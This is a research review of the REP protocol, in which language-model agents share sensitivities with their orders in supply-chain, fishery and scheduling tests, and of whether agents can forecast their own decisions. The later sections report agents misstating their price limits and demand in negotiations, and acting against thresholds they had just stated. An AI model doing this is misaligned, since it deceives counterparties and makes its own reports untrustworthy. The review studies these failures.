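"Agg" stands for whatever method combines the messages. It can be a numerical rule, such as a weighted average, or a language model that reads the messages and writes new values. Chopra and colleagues also give the update in another form, modelled on gradient descent:

*θ*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *θ*ᵢ(*t*) − *η* × *g*ᵢ(*t*)

Here *g* is the combined signal, which may depend on the variable's current value as well as the messages, and the step size *η* controls how far the variable moves.

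### A wholesaler's week with invented numbers

Chopra and colleagues don't print the combining rule their agents used, so both the rule and the numbers in this example are invented. The example has one coordination variable, the share of any stock shortage that an agent tries to make up at once. The wholesaler starts with a share of 1.

The retailer orders 120 units. The wholesaler believes the rise will last, so it orders 160, including 40 to build up its stock, as in the festival example. It also reports that it would have ordered 36 more if the retailer's order had been 10% higher.

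Its neighbours have sent sensitivities too. The retailer's orders grow 1.25 times as fast as its sales, as before. The distributor would raise its order of 180 by 30 units if its incoming orders rose by 10%, a ratio of 1.67. Agents with such neighbours should react more gently, so the invented rule turns each ratio into a suggested share by dividing 1 by it. The suggestions are 0.8 and 0.6, with an average of 0.7. The wholesaler's share is 0.3 above that average, and with a step size of 0.5 it moves halfway:

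1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85

If the wholesaler faced the same order and shortage next week, it would now order 154 units instead of 160. If the retailer's order were 10% higher, the wholesaler would add only about 32 units instead of 36. The distributor receives this lower sensitivity and adjusts its own share, which affects what it sends to the factory. This is the "ripple" in the protocol's name. News from the retailer moves one stage at a time, so it takes three exchanges to reach the factory.

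If the neighbours kept sending the same sensitivities, the wholesaler's share would settle at 0.7, because the rule compares the average suggestion with the current share. Under the simpler update with the plus sign, identical messages would move the variable by the same amount every round until the neighbours changed their answers.

Messages travel in both directions, so the wholesaler's message to the retailer partly repeats what the retailer sent earlier. Chopra and colleagues don't explain how agents avoid counting this repeated information as new.

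### Combining numbers and combining words

Numerical sensitivities are easy to average, but a rule has to convert the average into the right units and move the variable in the right direction. In the group-scheduling test, an agent can report how its satisfaction changes with the ticket price. Suppose one neighbour reports −0.8 per dollar and another −0.2, for an average of −0.5. If the proposed price is $15 and the step size is 2, adding the step size times the average lowers the price to $14, which both would prefer. Subtracting it, as the gradient-descent version does, would raise the price to $16. The software must therefore reverse the sign somewhere, but the paper doesn't specify where.

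These price figures describe how much an agent likes a change, while the sensitivities in the supply-chain example describe what an agent would do in response to one. REP accepts both kinds of message, along with plain text.

A language model combines text by following a prompt written for the task. It might read the retailer's message "Current spike seems temporary" and return the wholesaler's stock target to 200 units, so the wholesaler would order 120. Textual sensitivities can therefore include ordinary forecasts as well as conditional statements, so comparing them with numerical ones doesn't isolate the benefit of using words.

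The median limits the effect of extreme proposals. If five agents propose ticket prices of $8, $10, $11, $12 and $40, the median is $11, while the average is $16.20. But the protocol takes the median across all agents, so something has to collect a value from each one, including agents that can't message each other directly.

### The Beer Game: lower costs after a jump in demand

All the tests in the October paper used Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024, with three to five trials per set-up. The Beer Game ran for 20 rounds, and customer demand doubled in round 4. The baseline agents sent their orders with a free-form explanation, such as "Ordering 12 units because inventory is low". The REP agents sent sensitivities with their orders.

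| | Total cost | Saving compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and free-form reasons | $7,300 | – |
| REP, numerical sensitivities | $4,680 | 36% |
| REP, textual sensitivities | $4,251 | 42% |

Under REP, the supply chain settled within three or four rounds of the jump, compared with more than ten in the baseline. The paper doesn't give the length of the delivery delays, so this result is hard to compare with those from other Beer Games. In the classic version, larger deliveries can't reach the retailer until four weeks after the jump.

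Numerical sensitivities alone produced 86% of the saving. Chopra and colleagues attribute the rest to details that can't be put into numbers, such as how a supplier behaves or whether a rise is temporary. A baseline agent could have included either detail in its explanation.

With so few trials, chance may also account for part of the results. Long and colleagues found that the spread between runs of the same Beer Game was 26% to 52% of the average cost, depending on the model. If costs here varied by 26% and each average came from five trials, the gap between $7,300 and $4,251 would be about three times its standard error, which is fairly convincing. If they varied by 52%, the gap would be only about 1.6 times its standard error, and chance could plausibly explain it. The gap between textual and numerical sensitivities would be smaller than its standard error in both cases. Chopra and colleagues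 used a low-randomness setting, which may have made their runs more consistent, but they don't report the spread between trials.

A later article, *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026), reports a cost of $2,619 under a central controller with full information. If that figure belongs to the same set-up as the October results, textual REP closed about 65% of the gap between the baseline and central control, and numerical REP closed 56%. The article also reports that REP beat teams of MIT business students, but it doesn't give the teams' costs.

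### The shared fishery: a slower decline

In Fishbanks, another classroom game, several companies share one stock of fish, and each decides how many boats to send to each fishing zone. A company that sends more boats earns more in the short run, but the fish reproduce slowly, so the stock collapses if every company does this. Unlike a Beer Game team, which shares its costs, the companies compete for profit.

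Chopra and colleagues ran the game with 12 agents for eight seasons and averaged the results over five trials. REP's final scores were 25.2% higher than the baseline's for sustainability, 28.9% higher for population health and 16.1% higher for coordination, although the paper doesn't define these measures. The baseline companies finished with a 2.5% loss, which the REP companies avoided.

The fish stock stayed above a "viability threshold" two seasons longer under REP but still declined. The text calls this outcome a "win-win", while the results caption describes a delayed collapse. The caption is more accurate, because REP didn't prevent the collapse.

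One message in this test was "We can maintain a conservative fleet size if others do the same". Conditional offers like this can help when each company would hold back only if the rest did too. The baseline companies could have written the same sentence in their explanations. REP also gave its agents a coordination variable for "sustainable quotas", and that name alone might prompt a model to fish less, much as telling agents to make "globally optimal decisions" may have influenced the Beer Game that Jiang and colleagues ran.

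The February 2026 article describes a longer game of 35 rounds with six identical agents. Both groups overfished at the start and reduced the stock from about 2,500 fish to below 200.

| | Baseline | REP |
|---|---|---|
| Fish stock after the crash | stuck at 29 | recovered to 701 |
| Total catch | 3,454 | 4,480 |
| Total profit | $25,324 | $44,100 |

Chopra attributes the recovery to timing. Most of the baseline agents eventually cut back, but at different times, and a single company that kept fishing hard could undo the others' restraint. REP agents cut back at roughly the same time. Acting together made the power stations fail, but it helps in a depleted fishery, where everyone needs to stop fishing at the same time.

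The REP fishery went through repeated declines and recoveries, so the figure of 701 depends on when the stock is counted, and it is still only 28% of the original stock. The total catch and profit are better evidence because they cover the whole game. Both clearly favour REP, but the article doesn't name the model or give the number of trials, and one lucky recovery could greatly change both totals.

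### Scheduling a film: agreement across a sparse network

Each agent in the scheduling test represents a person with a budget and a timetable, and the group must agree on a time and price for seeing a film. In every round, agents say whether they would take part and how changes in time or price would affect them. REP updates the proposal, the agents vote again, and the median rule produces the next proposal.

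Chopra and colleagues first ran 20 agents on networks with different numbers of missing connections. They counted a group as converged when agreement reached 70%.

| Network | Rounds REP needed to converge |
|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4 |
| 30% sparse | 6 |
| 60% sparse | 9 |

REP reached 70–75% agreement in all three networks. The baseline never got above 35%, even when every agent could message every other agent. Chopra and colleagues think that conflicting messages overwhelmed the baseline agents, and that REP worked despite missing connections because sensitivities spread from neighbour to neighbour.

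The median step offers a simpler explanation. If it gives every agent the same new proposal, it links parts of the network that have no direct connection. According to the section on scheduling, the baseline had no mechanism to align the full network. If so, REP could select one proposal for everybody and the baseline could not, and that alone could produce most of the difference. Agents that sent only a preferred time and price might also have reached agreement if someone had announced the median each round.

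The researchers then compared groups of 5 to 200 agents. REP converged at every size, while the baseline failed beyond 20 agents. However, the researchers write that the results chart "projects" the number of rounds, and their general description of the test mentions only 5 to 20 agents, so some of the results for larger groups may be extrapolations. At 200 agents, sending sensitivities took only 3% of the running time, compared with 38% for the language model's work and 59% for waiting. REP assumes that all agents act in step, but agents from different firms may not do so.

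### What the comparisons leave open

Chopra and colleagues attribute the gains entirely to structured sensitivities, because the protocol and the baseline used the same model, network, message transport and consensus rule. This is the main reason to take the results seriously, since it rules out a better model or a better-connected group as the cause. The baseline also resembles how many developers connect agents today.

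But besides changing what the messages contained, REP gave each agent coordination variables that carried over from round to round, a step that combined the neighbours' messages, and, in the textual version, instructions for a language model to perform that step. To separate these effects, the researchers would need to vary what agents send independently of how the software processes it.

| What agents send | No coordination variables | Coordination variables updated every round |
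|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | Not tested | Not tested |
| Decisions and free-form reasons | Baseline | Not tested |
| Decisions and sensitivities | Not tested | REP |

A language model could turn free-form reasons into a stock target as easily as it does textual sensitivities. If the baseline had included that step, the comparison would be much better evidence of what sensitivities contribute. Another useful comparison group would keep coordination variables but ignore its neighbours, because Claude 3 Haiku may have benefited simply from being given a stock target, which the newer models in the Beer Games run by Long and colleagues often set for themselves. A variable that moves in small steps also damps an agent's reactions, which can be enough to prevent overshooting.

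REP's gain over agents that share only decisions isn't necessarily larger than its gain over the baseline, because explanations sometimes make a group perform worse. This happened in the simulated trading firm that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues studied.

The paper also disagrees with itself on several points.

| | One passage | Another passage |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in Fishbanks | 5–8 | 12 |
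| Length of each game | 20 rounds in all tests | 8 seasons in Fishbanks |
| Rounds REP needs with 5–200 agents | 3–9 | 3–15 |
| Baseline with 20 scheduling agents | At most 35% agreement | Converges in 7–10 rounds |
| Baseline's consensus rule | Same as REP's | No mechanism to align the network |
| REP's improvement | 41–100% across three tests | 25.2% in Fishbanks |

Some of these conflicts may be harmless. A season could contain several rounds, and the two scheduling results might come from different networks. The conflict over the consensus rule matters most because, depending on which account is right, the scheduling test compares either two kinds of message or having a group decision rule with having none. The Beer Game gives REP the best support of the three tests because it needs no group vote and even numerical sensitivities came with a large saving.

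### Replication and newer models

The evidence for REP still comes from its creators, and no independent group appears to have published a replication. The research group's GitHub page, AgentTorch, lists a repository for the protocol but shows no programming language for it, so the repository may contain documentation rather than working code.

The October 2025 version of the REP paper does not test adversarial behaviour or privacy, although Chopra writes that the paper studies both. That version assumes that agents cooperate and report their sensitivities truthfully, and leaves protection against false reports to future work.

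The newest model named in published REP results is Claude 3 Haiku. This is a serious gap, because a better model alone can save more than REP did. In the Beer Games run by Long and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70% without any extra sharing. The two set-ups differ too much to compare the savings directly, but a stronger model would probably leave REP with less waste to remove.

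The information-sharing experiments by Yadav and colleagues suggest the same. Explicit instructions roughly doubled the performance of models that had lacked competence at the task. If Haiku's main difficulty was working out what to do with its neighbours' messages, REP may have helped by doing that for it. A newer model might make sense of 19 conflicting messages about film times without that help.

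Stronger models could also make REP work better, since they may write more accurate sensitivities and combine them more sensibly. A rerun of the Beer Game with a current model, more trials and the missing comparison groups would show which effect is larger. This would take little compute, as the original game has four agents and 20 rounds.

### Cisco's Internet of Cognition

Vijoy Pandey, a co-author of REP, has since proposed a much broader system called the "Internet of Cognition". Pandey heads Outshift, the part of Cisco that develops new technologies. His *Scaling Out Superintelligence* (2026) argues that agents can now exchange messages but can't "think together", which the new system is meant to change. According to The Next Platform's *Agentic AI Is Teed Up For the Internet Of Cognition*, the proposal extends a Cisco plan from a year earlier for agents from different vendors to find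 one another and work together.

The proposal has three layers:

- **Cognition state protocols** let agents agree on goals and negotiate.
- **A cognition fabric** stores shared knowledge and controls who may see it.
- **Cognition engines** help agents solve problems together or enforce limits on cost, security and legal compliance.

For example, agents for an airline, a hotel and a car-hire firm would plan one holiday together instead of each making the best booking it could alone.

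One of the three protocols sends a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Another sends a compressed version of them, and the third, the Semantic State Transfer Protocol, sends words, labels or formal logic that people can inspect. The third is the most natural fit for sensitivities because it is meant to work between companies and between different models. But Pandey's paper mentions neither REP nor sensitivities, and it reports no experiments. VentureBeat described the architecture as a call to action rather than a finished product, with Outshift still writing the code and specifications.

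Outshift has since released *IoC CFN Cognitive Agents*, a software package that uses the semantic protocol together with NegMAS, an existing program for automated negotiation. Mycelium's *Adaptive Agent Coordination* describes an open-source system built on related components. In its example, two agents negotiate over a house. A mediating program works out what each agent wants and lists the issues, such as the price and a deck with city views, with several options for each issue. The agents then take turns proposing a package of options, which the other accepts or rejects, until they agree.

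This approach relies on a mediator, which REP was designed to avoid, and the agents exchange offers instead of sensitivities. Still, each acceptance or rejection shows how an agent responds to one package, so a long negotiation gradually reveals some of the flexibility that an agent could share at once by sending a sensitivity. Negotiation takes more messages, but the agents respond to actual offers, whereas an agent that sends a sensitivity has to predict what it would do.

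## Whether agents can predict their own decisions

A retailer's agent that says it would order 15 more units if demand rose by 10% is predicting its own behaviour. In the tests by Chopra and colleagues, each agent wrote its order and its sensitivity in a single reply of at most 300 tokens, which left little room to work out what it would order under each changed condition. Chopra and colleagues don't report whether these predictions were accurate.

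### When a wrong forecast is worse than none

Suppose the wholesaler learns that a heatwave will raise the retailer's sales by 10% next week. The retailer usually orders 120 units but will in fact order 135. The wholesaler has to set stock aside today.

| The retailer's statement | Stock set aside | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 15 units short |
| "15 more" | 135 | Exactly right |
| "40 more" | 160 | 25 units too many |
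| "15 fewer" | 105 | 30 units short |

If the true change is *b* and the stated change is *s*, a wholesaler that believes the statement is off by |*b* − *s*|, while one that hears nothing and assumes no change is off by |*b*|. The statement helps only if *s* lies between 0 and 2*b*, here between 0 and 30 extra units. A stated slope always does harm if it has the wrong sign or is more than twice as steep as the true slope.

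A wholesaler that can make a decent guess has less to gain. If it assumes that orders rise in proportion to sales, it sets aside 132 units, and only a stated change between 12 and 18 would improve on that.

### Testing a stated change

To test a sensitivity, a developer records how the agent says its order would change if one condition changed, then changes that condition in the agent's input, runs the agent again and compares the orders. The second run should start in a fresh conversation, because an agent that can see its own forecast may order whatever matches it.

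One rerun tells the developer little, because a language-model agent can place different orders when nothing has changed. Suppose the retailer's orders have a standard deviation of *σ* = 10 units between identical runs. The difference between one ordinary run and one changed run then has a standard deviation of about 14, so an agent whose average response is exactly 15 units could easily appear to respond by 1 or by 29. With *m* runs under each condition, the standard error of the average difference is

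*σ* × √(2/*m*)

Twenty runs of each bring it down to 3.2 units.

Running the agent more times shows whether it described its average response correctly, but doesn't make its next order more predictable. Even a perfect forecast of the average will typically miss a single order by about 10 units.

### What explanations tell a reader

Research on this problem began with the ordinary explanations models give for their answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed judging an explanation by whether a reader can use it to predict the model's answers to other questions.

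Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this idea to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Five other language models, acting as readers, then predicted its verdict on a patient who differed in one or two features. They did this once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is the share of the readers' errors that the explanation removed:

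(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The share ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. At 37%, a reader who was right 70% of the time without an explanation would be right 81% of the time with one.

Randomness explains only part of the remaining error. For Qwen3-32B, explanations removed 35.6% of errors, while an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have removed 77.8%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 34.9% and 91.0%.

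In 5% to 15% of cases, all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the four men.

These results give some support for having agents share plain reasons for their decisions. Although a reason concerns a single decision, it often helps a reader guess what the agent would do in a similar case.

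### Thresholds and slopes

Models do much worse when they have to say how far a condition must move before their decision changes. A wholesaler, for example, might want to know how large a price rise would make the retailer switch suppliers. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on simple predictions, such as whether a house costs more than $1.5 million. They collected each model's answer for every possible combination of features, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. Then they asked each model to edit a case so that the model would give the opposite answer.

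With no further instructions, OpenAI's o3 always made edits that changed its answer, but across the three datasets they went further than necessary by 16%, 42% and 50% of the largest possible distance. When it had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it chose the largest house available 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest edit that would work, o3 changed its answer only about 40% of the time. Averaged over all models and datasets, the models found the smallest effective edit in 15% of cases.

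The researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording, so unstable answers weren't the main reason for the failures. Telling DeepSeek-R1 70B to predict its own answers step by step raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) comes closest among published tests to checking whether models can report a numerical sensitivity. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 imaginary characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had random weights for five attributes, which the training examples never stated. The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices per character and estimated from these the weights the models were actually using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state those weights.

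| Correlation between stated and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences learned in training | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after practice at reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own preferences for new characters | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after practice at reporting weights | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The models' reports clearly reflected their actual weights to some degree, and practice improved the reports even for preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled. But a correlation measures only whether larger stated weights go with larger actual ones. If an agent reported every slope as exactly twice its actual value, the correlation would be perfect, yet the wholesaler in the heatwave example would do no better than if it had heard nothing.

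An agent can also state a rule correctly and then fail to follow it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), poker-playing agents wrote down their estimates and the numerical threshold for a decision before acting. In 11% of its decisions, Claude Haiku 4.5 computed both correctly but then chose a more cautious move, justifying it with phrases such as "marginal strength". DeepSeek-Reasoner did this in 3% of its decisions. In those cases, a neighbour that relied on the stated threshold would expect bolder play than it got.

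### Whether a neighbour could guess as well

A sensitivity is worth sending only if it contains information the neighbour couldn't have worked out alone. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) reported that models have such inside knowledge, because a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained to predict the first one's behaviour. Critics have offered a simpler explanation. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), one group found that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model has no advantage in predicting itself beyond being most similar to itself.

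*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with several kinds of outside guess. It covered 12 model versions and nine sets of tests. One set measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in each of many school subjects, and the model then had to predict its rate for each subject. Like predicting a sensitivity, this required the model to know how its behaviour changes with the conditions.

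| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, shown its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside model shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", shown the same questions | 0.28 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

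The models' predictions were no more accurate when they were asked about themselves. They also predicted a lower rate of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they saw only a description. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better than smaller models at predicting their own behaviour.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues did find a small advantage. A model's own explanations removed 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more of the readers' errors than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. The two results are compatible, since explaining one decision in a narrow task is easier than estimating how often one does something across many situations. Sending a sensitivity with an order resembles the easier task. But a neighbour running a comparable model could probably guess most of the information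 in it if it knew the sender's situation. Trading partners usually don't know each other's stock or instructions, so a self-forecast may be useful to them even if the agent has no special insight into itself.

### Training agents to forecast themselves

Without training, models can fail at even a yes-or-no question about their own decisions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave models questions containing a hint, such as a professor's opinion. They asked each model whether its answer would change without the hint, and checked its prediction by running it ten times with the hint and ten times without. On questions about moral disputes, the small Qwen3-8B always said yes and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B always said no, so neither model's replies indicated which answers would change.

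The researchers then trained both models on tens of thousands of questions about other changes to prompts, with answers taken from actual reruns. After this training, Qwen3-8B answered yes on the moral disputes in 82% of the cases where the hint mattered and 9% of the cases where it didn't. The larger model still answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the hint mattered. On a broader set of prompt changes, both trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model given the same conversation.

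Such training can change the behaviour that the model is learning to describe. Blandfort and Pawar found this when they trained four models on the models' own records, and the improvement didn't carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, had more success by adding a penalty that kept the model's behaviour close to the original, though it still drifted a little. When the old and new behaviour called for different descriptions, the model described the new behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task, although all its training examples described the old. Without the penalty, its descriptions fitted the old behaviour better.

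A firm could train its ordering agent in the same way, but it would first have to rerun the agent many times to produce the examples.

### Running the agent instead of asking it

Those reruns can also replace the self-forecast. The retailer's software runs this week's prompt several times as written and several times with the sales figure raised by 10%, without placing any of the orders the model gives. It then sends the wholesaler the difference between the average orders from the two sets of runs.

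For *k* changed conditions and *m* runs of each, the software needs *km* runs plus *m* runs of the unchanged prompt. The real order can count as one of these, so the number of extra calls is

(*k* + 1)*m* − 1

The next table again assumes that orders vary by 10 units between identical runs.

| Runs per condition | Standard error of each sensitivity | Extra calls, 2 conditions | Extra calls, 5 conditions |
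|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 units | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 6.3 units | 14 | 29 |
| 20 | 3.2 units | 59 | 119 |
| 80 | 1.6 units | 239 | 479 |

A 20-round Beer Game with four agents involves 80 orders. Measuring two sensitivities for each order with 20 runs per condition would add 4,720 calls. No extra calls are needed if the agent reports its own sensitivities with each order. The added calls take little compute for a small model that replies with a number, but a lot for an agent that reasons at length or consults other systems before each order.

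Developers can reduce the number of runs. If the response is close to a straight line, they can test a 20% rise and halve the result, which also halves the standard error. They can also try to make chance affect both conditions in the same way. The reference program in *STOCKTAKE* (2026), an inventory test for language-model agents, does this by judging each action on a short list against the same 200 or so simulated futures. If a similar method gave the two sets of orders a correlation of 0.5, the retailer would need half as many runs. This is harder with a language model, because changing the prompt also changes how the model uses its random numbers.

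The reruns have to use the agent's real prompt. When Blandfort and Pawar measured models on newly invented situations that matched a general description, the results correlated at only 0.14 with behaviour in the actual tests. The developer must also decide exactly what "demand rises by 10%" means, which a self-reported sensitivity can leave vague. A one-week rise with full shelves may produce a different order from a lasting rise with empty ones.

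### Rules that fix the answer in advance

Economists often ask people in experiments what they would do in each possible situation, then carry out the answer for the situation that arises. These answers are binding, but they may differ from what people would choose in the moment. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) found no significant difference in cooperation between people who planned in advance and people who decided in the moment. In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025), games lasted significantly longer than in move-by-move play when people made an abbreviated form of plan, but not when they made full plans.

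An agent can bind itself in a similar way by writing its ordering rule as a program. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) describes a rule of this kind, designed by a language model:

order = *T* − *m* − *γ*√*v*, but never below zero or above a fixed limit

Here *T* is a stock target, *m* is the usable stock that the firm expects to have just before the order arrives, *v* measures the uncertainty, and *γ* sets how much that uncertainty affects the order. With *T* = 200, *m* = 60, *γ* = 1 and *v* = 400, the order is 120 units. If higher sales cut the expected stock to 45 and nothing else changes, the order is 135. The retailer can calculate that sensitivity exactly, with no extra calls to the model and no random error.

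The calculation is only as reliable as the firm's commitment to the rule. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compares two ways of combining a language model with a standard ordering formula. In one, the model supplies the formula's inputs, so the retailer can calculate how the order responds to each input but still has to predict how the model would revise the inputs. In the other, the formula recommends an order that the model can override, so the retailer also has to predict when it will.

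## Whether agents report their flexibility honestly

A retailer that can calculate its sensitivity exactly may still have a good reason to report a different figure. If an agent admits that it can wait, pay more or fish less, the others have a reason to make it do so. In the Fishbanks test, for example, a company that admitted it could manage with fewer boats risked leaving the fish to its rivals. Chopra and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that agents report truthfully.

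### Two retailers that could both wait

Suppose a wholesaler is 40 cases short this week and asks two retailers, A and B, whether they can wait a week for part of their orders. Both can, at a cost of $1 for each late case. They know this about each other, but the wholesaler can only go by what they say. If both say they can wait, it delays 20 cases for each. If only one does, that retailer waits for all 40. If neither does, the wholesaler orders an express delivery for $60 and charges each retailer $30.

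| Cost to A, cost to B | B says it can wait | B says it can't |
|---|---|---|
| **A says it can wait** | $20, $20 | $40, $0 |
| **A says it can't** | $0, $40 | $30, $30 |

If B admits it can wait, A saves $20 by claiming that A can't. If B claims it can't wait, A still saves $10 by claiming the same. Each retailer therefore does better to hide its flexibility whatever the other does, so they pay $30 each instead of the $20 they would pay if both were honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and more capable agents would have the same reason to give false answers.

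### How much a costless message can convey

Economists call messages "cheap talk" when sending them involves no expense or commitment. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much information such messages carry when the sender and receiver want somewhat different things. In its model, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth, not the exact value.

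For example, a retailer knows next month's demand, but its supplier knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 units. The supplier wants to prepare exactly the amount demanded, while the retailer wants it to prepare 10 units more as a free cushion. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the amount prepared and the amount it wants. If the supplier believed the retailer's exact figures, the retailer would add 10 to each one, so the supplier can't take them at face value.

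The retailer can still report honestly using two vague messages. It says "low" if demand is below 130 and "high" if it is above, and the supplier prepares the midpoint of the range, 115 or 165. When demand is exactly 130, the retailer wants 140, which is equally far from both. It prefers 115 when demand is lower and 165 when demand is higher, so it never gains by sending the wrong message.

The next table gives the best result cheap talk can achieve in this example. The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between demand and what the supplier prepares.

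| Extra units the retailer wants | Different messages that can work | Supplier's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0 units |
| 1 | 7 | 5.7 units |
| 5 | 3 | 12.6 units |
| 10 | 2 | 17.6 units |
| 25 or more | 1 | 28.9 units |

With only one message, the supplier learns nothing and always prepares 150 units. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) explain that full honesty is possible when the two sides want the same thing, and that talk is useless when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Trading partners' interests usually lie between these extremes, so a retailer's "15 more units" may mean only "somewhat more".

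### Forecasts from buyers who want spare capacity

Manufacturers and their suppliers have a similar conflict over forecasts. *Contracting to Assure Supply* (Lariviere and Cachon, 2001) models a manufacturer that buys a critical component from a single supplier. The manufacturer sends a forecast and a contract, the supplier builds capacity, and the manufacturer places its final order after getting a better forecast. The manufacturer has an incentive to inflate the first forecast so that the supplier builds more. The supplier knows this and may distrust even an honest forecast, which hurts the whole supply chain. A similar incentive distorts orders in shortage gaming.

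A contract can make a forecast credible by making it expensive to exaggerate. Suppose extra capacity is worth $5,000 to a manufacturer that expects high demand, but only $1,000 to one that expects low demand. If a high forecast must come with a non-refundable payment of $2,000, only the manufacturer that expects high demand will send one. *Contracting to Assure Supply* examines contracts for credible forecasts both when the supplier has little freedom over capacity after accepting and when it has a lot.

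Real firms don't always have such contracts. Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues studied a buyer of custom-made production machines and its suppliers in *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (2005). They measured how often and how much the buyer revised its forecasts, and what share of the forecast orders it never placed. Suppliers gave worse service when forecasts were unreliable, and the buyer sent more inflated forecasts to suppliers with a record of poor service. Terwiesch and colleagues interpret both responses as penalties, and each penalty gives the other side another reason to retaliate.

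In *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Cohen, Ho and colleagues estimated how a supplier weighed its risks. The supplier behaved as if a cancelled order cost about twice as much as a delay, and holding finished goods about three times as much as a delay. It therefore started work late, which undid much of the benefit of receiving forecasts early.

Long relationships can encourage honesty because firms can compare past forecasts with actual orders and punish exaggeration. Ren (2003), in *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain*, found that honest sharing is more likely when the industry is stable, firms value the relationship, and over-forecasting is fairly easy to detect. A false report of how sensitive a firm's decisions are to demand is harder to detect than a false forecast, since a supplier may wait years for, say, a 30% fall in demand to test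 it.

### People are more honest than the theory predicts

Özer, Zheng and Chen tested forecast sharing in the laboratory in 2011. In their game, a supplier pays 60 experimental dollars per unit of capacity and sells each unit for 75 to a manufacturer, which resells it for 100. The manufacturer earns 25 per unit sold and pays nothing for unused capacity, so it always wants the supplier to build more. It privately sees a forecast between 100 and 400 units, and final demand differs from the forecast by up to 75 units either way. The manufacturer then sends the supplier a report, which can be false.

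Players meet a new anonymous partner every round, so they can't build a reputation. Standard theory predicts that reports will contain no information and that suppliers will ignore them. A supplier that ignored the reports and cared only about its average profit would build about 159 units every time.

In the original study, only eight people played this version of the game, for 100 rounds. *Replication Report for "Trust in Forecast Information Sharing"* (Leider, Keppler and colleagues, 2023) repeated it for 30 rounds with 44 people at Michigan and 46 at Cornell. At Michigan, reports rose by 0.75 units for each extra unit in the true forecast, and capacity rose by 0.59 units for each extra unit reported. The Cornell figures were 0.72 and 0.61. All four were clearly above the zero that theory predicts.

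The fitted lines for Michigan roughly show how much information reached the supplier. The last column shows what would happen if the supplier saw the true forecast and maximised its average profit.

| True forecast | Typical report | Typical capacity | Best capacity for an informed supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 201 | 168 | 105 |
| 250 | 276 | 212 | 205 |
| 350 | 351 | 256 | 305 |

Manufacturers with low forecasts exaggerated most, and those with high forecasts were nearly truthful on average. Suppliers discounted the reports but still built 88 more units after a forecast of 350 than after one of 150. These people were strangers with a financial reason to lie, so their partial honesty probably reflects a reluctance to deceive, which language-model agents may not share.

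### Language-model agents in negotiations

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language-model agents bargain over everyday goods such as rice and soap. Each buyer had a maximum price and each seller a minimum, and a deal between the two limits always benefited both. In some negotiations, only one side knew both limits. A separate model then rated how honest that side was about its own limit, on a scale from 0 (outright lies) through 2 (withholding information without lying) to 4 (full openness).

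The five models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had average scores between 1.01 and 1.26 when one side knew more than the other. A score of 1 means misleading but technically true. One seller that could accept $1.29 for rice called $1.95 a "fair price", which many people would consider ordinary haggling. But a seller running Claude Opus 4.7 claimed its minimum price was about $1 higher than it really was.

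Agents also misstate their demand, and the direction depends on what they stand to gain. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a buyer privately knew whether its demand was high or low. High-demand buyers had reason to hide it, because the seller might otherwise ask for more money. They posed as low-demand buyers in 13.8% of turns in an average negotiation, while low-demand buyers posed as high-demand ones in 1.3%. Most buyers were fairly open, however. When buyers made the first offer, those with high demand asked for 78 units on average and those with low demand asked for 42.

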